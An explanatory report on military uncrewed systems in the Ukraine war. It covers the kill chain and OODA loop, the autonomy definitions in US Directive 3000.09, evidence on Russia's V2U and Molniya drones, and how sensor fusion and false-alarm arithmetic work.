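# Uncrewed systems from combat to support: joining autonomous weapons to sensors and command and control

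## Combat, support and the steps from detection to strike

Uncrewed systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no person aboard. Armed forces flew large uncrewed aircraft long before 2022, but small, cheap drones became everyday equipment for both armies in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year. Soldiers use uncrewed systems to watch the enemy, drop bombs and lay mines, and also to carry water forward and bring the wounded back. A small drone carries little more than a camera or a modest explosive charge, so its usefulness depends on its connections to other sensors that show its crew where to look, software that puts the readings on one map, and an officer with the authority to order a strike. Armed forces are now joining these parts together, mainly to shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it.

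### Tooth and tail

Soldiers call the part of a force that fights, such as rifle squads and tank crews, its "tooth". The "tail" is the part that supports them, including fuel drivers, cooks, mechanics, surgeons and payroll clerks. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007), a US Army history of the subject, defines the tooth-to-tail ratio as the number of troops in combat roles relative to the number in noncombat roles. It divides the tail into logistics (supply, transport, repair and medicine), "life support" (running bases, including services such as the post newspaper) and headquarters.

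An army's list of units understates how many of its troops do support work. In the American force in France in November 1918, combat units held 65 percent of the troops, but the fighting share fell to 53 percent once McGrath excluded the headquarters and supply staff in those units. Some jobs also count as combat or support depending on the task. He counts military police as combat troops when they protect convoys in a war without a safe rear area, and as noncombat troops when they guard a prison for American soldiers awaiting court-martial. Drones make classification even harder. Ukraine's larger bomber drones drop munitions and lay mines, but also deliver food, batteries and medical supplies, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), a field study from a London defence institute.

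### Uncrewed and autonomous

A machine is uncrewed if nobody is aboard, and autonomous to the extent that software makes choices a person would otherwise make. All four combinations of these properties exist, though people often confuse them. An ordinary army truck has a driver who controls it entirely. An airliner on autopilot has a crew aboard while software holds its course and height. A first-person-view (FPV) drone has nobody aboard and very little autonomy. A pilot in a headset steers it by live video, as the Institute for the Study of War describes, and usually crashes it into the target.

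For a drone that is both uncrewed and autonomous the usual example is Russia's V2U. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the V2U fully autonomous. They also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that receives only a goal and then plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it, and that Russia has come closest. The two statements fit together only if "fully autonomous" means something less than that. (US policy draws its own line, at weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.)

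Most uncrewed systems in the war are far from that end of the scale. Bondar and Mande describe a "tether", the continuous link to an operator without which most drones fall or drift off course. Some machines tolerate more delay in this link than others. Ukrainian ground robots move at only 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, so a driver far behind the front can cope with video that arrives two seconds late. According to RUSI's study, an FPV pilot with the same delay would probably crash.

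### The kill chain, step by step

The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, calls the process by which militaries attack targets a "kill chain". The US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This list grew out of a remark in October 1996 by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

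In a hypothetical example, a pickup truck loaded with ammunition drives along a tree line at dusk on the Russian side, two kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian position. A Ukrainian reconnaissance drone circles overhead.

In the find step, the drone's camera sends video to an operator, who notices a moving shape. Software may have marked the shape first, since automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande.

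The operator now has to fix the target. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that this means establishing its coordinates. The drone's position and camera angle give a point on the ground, which the operator compares with a map. She must also check that the shape is an enemy military vehicle and not a farmer's. Then she enters the vehicle in Delta, the Ukrainian software that keeps a shared digital map of the battlefield.

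*Track.* The operator keeps the camera on the pickup, because at 40 kilometres an hour it covers more than 600 metres a minute and its coordinates are soon out of date. If her drone's battery runs low, another crew's drone has to take over before hers turns back.

*Target.* Before anyone aims, a commander decides whether to strike and picks the weapon. A howitzer works in fog and through jamming, but may need eight to ten shells to be sure of a soft target. An FPV drone can chase a moving vehicle, but not in bad weather, and radio jamming, including by the commander's own side, can bring it down. Because the evening is clear, the commander chooses an FPV drone, checks that no friendly soldiers are near the track and has friendly jammers on the drone's frequency switched off.

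In the *engage* step, one crew member fixes the explosive charge to the drone and the pilot flies it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a navigator beside the pilot who follows the reconnaissance drone's video and helps with the map. The pilot steers the drone into the target's engine.

*Assess.* The reconnaissance drone is still overhead, and its operator sees the pickup stopped and smoking. If the pickup is only disabled, the commander goes back to choosing a weapon. Crews often get this step wrong. Ukrainian analysts told RUSI that drones destroy about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claims, because the Russians recover and repair many of the guns that drones hit.

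The same six steps apply to a heavy bomber. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike on 7 April 2003, when somebody reported at about 2 p.m. that Saddam Hussein was in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. The process took only about an hour, but Saddam Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. Completing the later steps quickly does not help if the target is not where the first report put it.

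### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

The kill chain is organised around a target, while the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop is organised around a person who has to choose. The loop comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist of conflict. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but in 1989 he still described four steps in a straight line, and he sketched the loop only in the early 1990s.

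In the invented case, the commander observes the pickup on a screen, then orients by working out what it means. It is the fourth vehicle on that track since noon, so somebody may be stocking a position for an attack. The commander decides to destroy it now instead of following it to the ammunition store, which might be a more valuable target. The commander acts by giving the order to the crew, and the cycle starts again with whatever the camera shows next.

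The pickup's driver also has a decision cycle. He hears propellers, guesses that the drone is after him, and must either speed up or pull in under the trees. Operating inside his loop means striking before he finishes it, or changing the situation so fast that his choice no longer fits. A better video link lets the commander observe seconds sooner, but it helps much less with orienting because she still has to understand what she sees.

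### Command and control, and the people behind one drone

Someone must have the authority to approve the strike on the pickup and a way to tell the crew. Armed forces call this command and control. The US definition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reproduces, is the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. In practice, the commander sends orders, receives reports and uses them to correct the orders.

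The primer breaks the subject into who, what, when, where and how. Here the "who" is the officer with authority to approve the strike, and the "what" is the drone crews and guns she can use. The "when" is the time left before the pickup reaches cover, and the "where" is the stretch of front she is responsible for. The "how" is radios, video links and Delta. Small drones have changed the "who" most visibly. A unit with its own drones does not have to ask a distant headquarters for an aircraft, and OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, says drones held by units in the combat zone have drastically shortened the chain of command.

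Even with that chain shortened, a strike still takes several people. Bondar and Mande count three to six for a single FPV drone hitting a target: a pilot for each drone in the package, an operator watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Striking the pickup would take five, since the reconnaissance drone needs a pilot too.

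Ukrainian crews give similar numbers. One soldier in Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* says the basic team is a pilot, a spotter and a technician. In Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* (2026), a crew hunting Russian vehicles 50 to 60 kilometres behind the front has a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper. Job titles vary between units. Euromaidan Press' *New "spotter" specialists join Ukraine's drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) reports that the K-2 unit's "spotters", who train for two weeks, arm the drone so that the pilot can concentrate on flying.

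None of these counts includes the people who repair the drones or drive the batteries forward. The crews are also in danger. FPV pilots have to stay put while they fly, and a reconnaissance team can have 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so the team cannot leave quickly once the enemy has located it. According to RUSI's study, Russian forces hunt Ukrainian drone pilots to push them further back and reduce how far their drones can reach.

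### How much of the fighting drones do

Bondar and Mande put drones at roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukrainian officials have given figures from 60 to 95 percent within a year, partly because they measure different things. Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces used drones in around 60 percent of strikes on frontline targets. He also counted more than 304,000 drone flights and nearly 2,000 ground robot tasks in November. Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* reports that seven weeks later President Zelenskyy put the share at over 80 percent of strikes on enemy targets, though practice is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

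The newest figure is from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. In July 2026 he said that drones caused about 95 percent of Russian losses along the front (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). By September he was giving 95 percent as the share of battlefield strikes rather than losses (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Figures from outside Ukraine are scarcer. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence service, attributes 70 to 80 percent of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones. Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones* reports that Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, attributed 96 percent of just over 35,000 Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones. His figure seems to come from Ukraine's own count, because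 the Ukrainian defence ministry lists 33,989 drone casualties for that month, which is 96 percent of a total that size.

*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (ArmyInform, 2026) reports that the ministry had counted 302,000 Russian casualties in 2026 by 25 October, each with a video in Delta checked by Brave1, a government technology body. The videos are good evidence that the strikes happened, but a weaker basis for estimating drones' share of casualties. Drones film their own strikes, while mines and shells often kill with no camera nearby, so a count of videos will miss more of those deaths. The Latvian range is the safer estimate for 2025. The share in 2026 may well be higher, though probably not by as much as the Ukrainian figures suggest.

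### Revolution or one more step

Analysts disagree about whether this is a revolution in warfare. Mandle (2026), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, an essay for the US Army War College, argues that it is one more step in a longer information revolution: drones have not changed strategic outcomes, defences against them are improving, and they still depend on people. He makes an exception for fully autonomous swarms, which might be revolutionary if they are built. Ryan and Hinote, in *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity*, republished by the Lowy Institute in Sydney, partly agree with him. They write that drones alone are disruptive but not transformational. In their view, drones transform war when combined with digital command and control and a mesh of civilian and military sensors, because junior leaders then see enough to act on their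 own. The disagreement is largely about whether a revolution must change strategic outcomes, as Mandle assumes, or only the way wars are fought. The Latvian service's assessment partly supports both views. It finds that drones make the war more dynamic tactically and a strategic breakthrough less likely, although an army's inability to break through could itself count as a strategic outcome. Mandle's argument is weakest on organisation. He treats Ukraine's independent drone units as a temporary adaptation, whereas OSW counts more than 60 drone formations and, since June 2024, a separate branch of the armed forces. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He writes of peace talks in 2025 as still to come, and his figure that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles seems to date from the same time.

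## Remotely operated, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends on the definition. The one that comes up most often in public debate is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the White House ordered another update in June 2026. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

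### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. Target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", for example choosing a particular truck or radar to attack.

The US definition of autonomous weapons includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves but are designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is roughly what people mean by a human "on the loop".

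A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

Remotely operated machines are the least autonomous, since a person elsewhere actively controls them. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it seems not to cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact.

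The phrase "specific target group" limits what an operator can select at once. A particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships counts, but a general class of targets or a single type, such as one model of tank, does not. Without this limit, an officer could "select" every T-72 tank in eastern Ukraine, and a weapon that hunted them for a week would qualify as semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an essay in the American law and security journal *Just Security*, treats it as unclear whether "any armored vehicle" would be specific enough, but under the directive's glossary it would not be. The glossary does not specify how closely a group has to stay together or how long a selection remains valid.

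Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on its materials or how well it flies. A cruise missile that crosses a mountain range by itself to hit a bunker an officer chose is semi-autonomous, while a plywood drone that can only fly in circles and dive at the first truck its camera recognises is autonomous.

The definitions overlap in one place. The autonomous category depends on what a weapon can do, and the semi-autonomous category on what people intend it to do, so a weapon that could select its own targets but always waits for approval fits both. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that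 the operator makes the final call on each attack. The directive's approval rules for such weapons depend on intended use. A weapon with both modes goes through the procedure for autonomous weapons, while one that its owners mean to use only semi-autonomously does not, whatever its software could do. Commanders may not later use or modify it as an autonomous weapon without approval, but the barrier is then a rule and perhaps a software setting.

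### Approval before development and before fielding

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials, on top of the ordinary procurement rules. Formal development requires approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. For approval before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

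Formal development starts fairly late, which in a major programme means at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering the actual product. Laboratories can therefore build and test early versions before any senior official signs off. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, including a prototype that a unit takes to war.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions, and that its target selection accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. Lawyers do a preliminary review at this stage and another before fielding. If the developers later change the weapon substantially, for example with new algorithms or new kinds of target, it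 goes through both rounds again.

The most important exemption from senior review is for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them against attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers ("time-critical or saturation attacks"). These weapons may select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The Department of Defense similarly exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt.

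In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Even with a waiver, the armed services would have to conduct a legal review of the weapon, and its operators would have to follow the law of war, because other parts of the directive require both.

US policy requires appropriate human judgment, which, as Just Security points out, does not mean that an operator must be in constant control. Nor does the policy require a human in the loop, someone who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. The directive does not contain the phrase, and its two-stage review of autonomous weapons would have no purpose if the policy forbade them.

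The belief probably comes from US practice. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), current American concepts of operation require a person to make the final decision to engage. Just Security has found no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and reads the directive as not currently authorising any. That reading goes beyond the text, which does not ban offensive autonomous weapons and only requires officials to sign off on them. They could do so without changing the policy.

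### Hard cases

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. A crew fires one at an enemy frigate beyond the horizon, and minutes later the missile's seeker (its radar or camera) switches on and steers for the ship it finds. Although the seeker makes the last identification, the directive still counts the missile as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the frigate is the only thing within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The crew selects the target by how it aims and times the launch. If the crew instead fires the same missile into a strait because an enemy ship might be there, nobody has selected a target, and the missile is operating as an autonomous weapon.

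Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which in automatic mode detects an incoming missile, classes it as a threat and fires without an order. In that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, since the crew can stop it. It also fits the exemption from senior review, because the target is equipment, there are sailors aboard and they have only seconds to respond. The exemption would not cover the same gun set up on land to fire at approaching soldiers. Phalanx has been at sea since about 1980, so the United States has had autonomous weapons, by its own definition, for decades.

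Terminal guidance steers a weapon automatically in the last part of its flight. For example, an FPV pilot chasing a pickup full of ammunition might mark it on her screen from 500 metres away, then lose her video to a jammer. Software on the drone keeps the marked shape in the middle of the picture and flies into it. The drone is semi-autonomous even though nobody can call it back, because the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to home in on a target that the operator has selected. If the pickup passes behind a barn and the software mistakenly steers the drone into a civilian car on the other side, this is an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. The drone would be an autonomous weapon if its designers had programmed it to look for another vehicle whenever it lost the first.

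A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, attacks radars this way by homing in on their signals. Its users choose the area and the type of target but not the individual radar. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which seems too cautious, because a type of target is not a specific target group. The same reasoning applies to a drone programmed to find any T-72 in a box ten kilometres wide. A smaller box limits the harm from a mistake, but the software still selects the tank. The case becomes like that of the missile and the frigate only if the officer knows that the box contains a single T-72 and wants to attack that one.

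Outside observers often cannot tell whether a weapon was remotely operated, semi-autonomous or autonomous. In 2021 a United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. An attack without a data link could still have been semi-autonomous, because an operator could have selected a truck as the target before the connection was lost.

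A swarm that divides targets from a human's list among its drones is semi-autonomous, however complex the method, because the directive lets software rank selected targets and time the shots. The difficulty comes when the list goes out of date. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation found by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the drones may search for them.

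The answer should depend on how the drones find the tanks again. If a reconnaissance drone has kept each tank in view the whole time, the swarm is attacking the tanks the commander selected. If the drones have to search the woods and recognise tanks afresh, they can identify them only by type and cannot distinguish a tank from that formation from one that was already parked there. It is hard to call that search semi-autonomous. Just Security regards the case as unsettled, and the directive sets no time limit on a selection. Under the directive, however, designers should make a weapon stop or obtain more operator input if it cannot complete an engagement as the commander intended. Here the swarm would have to send pictures back to the brigade or stop the attack. With its radio link jammed, it could only stop, although the ability to operate despite jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting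 such a swarm.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in the war in Ukraine finish an attack run that a pilot began. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian forces use AI for particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets and navigating the last stretch of a flight. The drones typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. By January 2026 front-line units were increasingly using drones that complete the final stage of an attack without a person, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian outlet's digest of New York Times reporting.

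In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in a semi-autonomous attack called Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, rank targets with onboard vision and detonate on impact.

Russia's mass-produced example is the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood that at first cost about $300. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes its basic homing system. The operator locks on to a target, and the onboard computer then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, correcting the flight path. The computer cannot distinguish a tank from a delivery van, but this distinction is unnecessary because the operator has already chosen the target. If jamming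 breaks the link after lock-on, the attack continues. Every mass-produced version has some form of this homing function. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs about $50,000.

Terminal guidance protects only the end of the flight. The pilot still needs a working link to find the target and lock on, and must be within the enemy's reach while doing this. A drone that can select its own target needs neither the link nor a pilot within the enemy's reach.

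### The V2U and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's V2U is the best-known candidate for such a drone. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms, and its battery-powered version flies 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence published details in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency named the drone's ability to search for and select targets by itself as its key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U has a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that is powerful enough to run image-recognition software. It navigates by comparing the camera's view with photographs of the terrain that its crew loads before launch, so jamming satellite navigation does not stop it.

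United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator could also fly early V2Us by hand over the Ukrainian mobile phone network. In May 2025, according to CSIS's study of Russia, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The study treats this as autonomous target selection, and even as a group decision. But V2Us that the Ukrainians intercepted that June and July still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones in May.

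The same study has better evidence from V2Us from October and November 2025. These had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch. The study also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings and fly as a loose swarm, though it describes this as an inference from images.

In mid-2025 it was reasonable to doubt that such drones selected their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that drones of this generation still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* agreed that well-trained software could detect and engage Ukrainian forces by itself, but said the claim was likely to involve "a lot of nuance". The V2Us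 without modems have since shown that such drones can operate without communication, though someone may still pick the exact target before launch.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Zelenskyy, describes how Russia uses such drones in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He says an operator can give an AI-driven drone a direction and an idea of what a warehouse looks like, and the drone attacks the first one it sees. The operator has ordered an attack on a type of building, so the drone is autonomous under the US definition. He also reports that Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 and are now putting AI on the much cheaper Molniya along the entire front.

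The most detailed case so far involves a Molniya that flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes what Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage of this drone and others in the city. The drones had Nvidia computers and no antennas. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Operators had programmed the Molniya to fly to that petrol station and, once close, to select its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

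Whether this drone was autonomous under Directive 3000.09 depends on what counts as its target, although news reports called it fully autonomous. A person chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software chose only where to hit it, much as a guided missile might aim for the engine of a tank, and the weapon was semi-autonomous. If the propane tanks were the targets, people had specified only a place and a type of target, and the weapon was autonomous. The investigators' published findings do not cover what the drone does if it sees a propane tank two streets before the station or finds none when it arrives, which would help to classify it.

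Nearly all the evidence on both drones comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have reason to publicise a frightening Russian weapon. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that the Nvidia module was the best proof of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but she also co-wrote the CSIS paper on defining autonomy, so her view does not independently confirm that paper. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile outlet's summary of the report, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Photographs of a computer also cannot establish how a drone worked, because a drone that merely followed terrain images to a fixed point would need the same camera and computer and would also need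 no antenna.

Russia has very likely fielded drones that nobody controls after launch. Some of them probably select their own targets from types they have been trained to recognise, but this is less certain because the claim depends on code that only the Ukrainian side has described. The evidence for swarming is weak.

On this reading, Bondar and Mande can be right both that the V2U is fully autonomous and that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy. End-to-end autonomy would include mission planning, which people do for the V2U. The directive's test covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a drone can pass it without being able to plan anything, as the V2U probably does.

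Ukraine is working on such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from them. Small Wars Journal relays an older claim that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Both Ukraine and the United States distinguish testing from fielding, although that distinction is hard to sustain when a test kills enemy soldiers.

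### Britain and China set the bar higher

Other governments have reserved the word "autonomous" for much more capable or more dangerous machines. The 2017 British doctrine on unmanned aircraft applied it to systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent and can choose among courses of action to achieve it. It used "automated" for machines that follow programmed rules to a predictable result. By that standard Phalanx and Harpy are automated, and the V2U almost certainly is too, since recognising a lorry does not require understanding why a commander wants it destroyed.

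In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover. They are lethal, they work without human intervention through the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A V2U without a modem has the first three most of the time, and perhaps the fourth in a town, but there is no evidence that it learns in flight. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, so a treaty that banned only such weapons would restrict China very little.

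## How readings from many sensors become one picture

A V2U picks its target from what one camera shows, but a target on a commander's map is usually based on several sources. For example, a drone may have filmed a truck, a radio operator may have picked up its driver's transmissions, and a villager may have reported it by phone. Sensor fusion combines such readings into one estimate of what is where. It can find objects that a single sensor would miss and remove many false alarms, but it can also make one mistake look like agreement between several sources.

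### From a noise to a track

Suppose a Shahed, a noisy propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, crosses a farming district at 180 kilometres an hour on a dark night.

*Detection* means noticing that something is there. Ukraine's Sky Fortress network does this with microphones. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in the US Army's air-defence journal, describes each sensor as a box on a mobile phone mast, with a dish to focus the sound and an Android phone and backup battery inside. Engineers choose how distinct a sound must be before the sensor reports it. A low threshold lets the sensor detect faint drones, but it also causes many false reports from sources such as motorbikes.

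*Classification* assigns the object to a type. The developers labelled many recordings and trained software on them to tell hostile engines from other noises. According to Davis, the first version correctly identified a hostile target only half the time.

*Association* means deciding whether two readings come from the same object. If four microphone masts pick up engine noise within ten seconds, they may have detected one drone or several. *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), an explainer from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes how each sensor sends its identity, coordinates and the time of the sound to a server, which calculates the drone's position. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a mast one kilometre further from the drone picks up the same noise about three seconds later. If a single position explains all four arrival times, the masts have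 probably detected one drone.

Then a radar reports something nearby. From the drone's speed and course, the server predicts that it should now be 10 kilometres along its route, with a typical error of 100 metres. The radar, with a typical error of 50 metres, measures the object at 10.15 kilometres. The typical error of the difference is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The gap of 150 metres is only 1.3 times that and could easily be chance, so the server accepts the match. If the gap were 600 metres, more than five times the typical error, the server would open a separate track for the object.

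*Tracking* joins the matched readings into a path. The standard method, the Kalman filter, predicts the next position and corrects the prediction with the new reading. It weights each in proportion to one divided by the square of its typical error, so the more precise one counts more. Here the radar gets 80 percent of the weight and the prediction 20 percent, which puts the drone at 10.12 kilometres. This estimate has a typical error of about 45 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar.

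Finally, the server attaches a confidence and an age to the track. Confidence in an object's position is separate from confidence in its identity, since a radar may locate something to within 50 metres without showing whether it is a drone or a goose. Age is the time since the last reading, but some readings are already old when they arrive. The sound of a Shahed three kilometres away takes about nine seconds to reach the microphone, during which the drone flies another 440 metres.

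Association is the step where fusion can make matters worse. If an ammunition truck and a grain truck pass behind the same barn and come out close together, the software may mistake each for the other. The grain truck then carries the high-confidence label that a drone crew gave the ammunition truck after looking at it carefully.

### What each sensor adds and misses

| Sensor | Adds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
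| Camera | Enough detail to tell a tank from a truck | Objects in darkness, fog or smoke, or under nets |
| Infrared | Warm engines and people, also at night | Cold vehicles, heat-masking covers, fine detail |
| Radar | Distance and speed at long range, in any light | Aircraft below the horizon or behind hills; the difference between a small drone and a bird |
| Microphone | Engine type, and low aircraft that radar misses | Quiet or distant objects, especially in wind or traffic |
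| Radio interception | The direction of a transmitter, often well beyond sight | Anything that does not transmit |
| Satellite | Large areas far behind the front | Events between passes and, for ordinary cameras, anything under cloud |
| Human report | Context, such as who is unloading the trucks | Exact position and time; people also err and lie |

Radar has trouble detecting low aircraft mostly because the Earth's curvature hides them. Over flat ground, a radar on a ten-metre mast can detect an aircraft at 2,000 metres from almost 200 kilometres away, but a drone at 50 metres from only about 40. Microphones on masts can cover part of the space below the radar's horizon. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey of drone detection, notes that microphones can also distinguish drones from birds by the sound of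 the propellers.

Radio interception works well against an ordinary FPV drone, which sends video to its pilot throughout its flight. It is useless against a V2U without a modem or a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. As both become more common, radio interception becomes less valuable to armies, which have relied on it heavily.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a drone surveying a district has 20 military vehicles and 980 cars, tractors and sheds in view. Its detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. That makes 19 true alerts and 49 false ones, so only 28 percent of alerts are right.

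The detector is good, but military vehicles are so rare here that the 5 percent of other vehicles it wrongly flags outnumber the 95 percent of military vehicles it correctly flags. On a supply road where half the vehicles are military, 95 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

If a second sensor of equal quality checks the 68 alerts and the operator keeps only those on which both agree, about 18 of the 19 true alerts remain, along with two or three of the 49 false ones. About 88 percent of the remaining alerts are then right, but the pair misses about two military vehicles instead of one.

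The 88 percent depends on the two sensors making independent errors. The second sensor must be no more likely to flag a shed that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless object, and no more likely to miss a tank that the first missed than any other tank.

A decoy that fools both sensors breaks this assumption. If the same 49 objects fool both, the second sensor confirms every false alarm, and still only about 28 percent of the confirmed alerts are right. Partial overlap also lowers accuracy. If ten of the 49 false alarms come from decoys that always trigger both sensors and the rest are chance errors, about 61 percent of the confirmed alerts are right.

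Reports can also share errors for more ordinary reasons. Two cameras may be filming through the same fog, or two drones may run the same recognition software, with the same gaps in its training. Or one video may reach the map twice, once from the drone's crew and once from an analyst who watched the stream, so that a single sighting appears as two.

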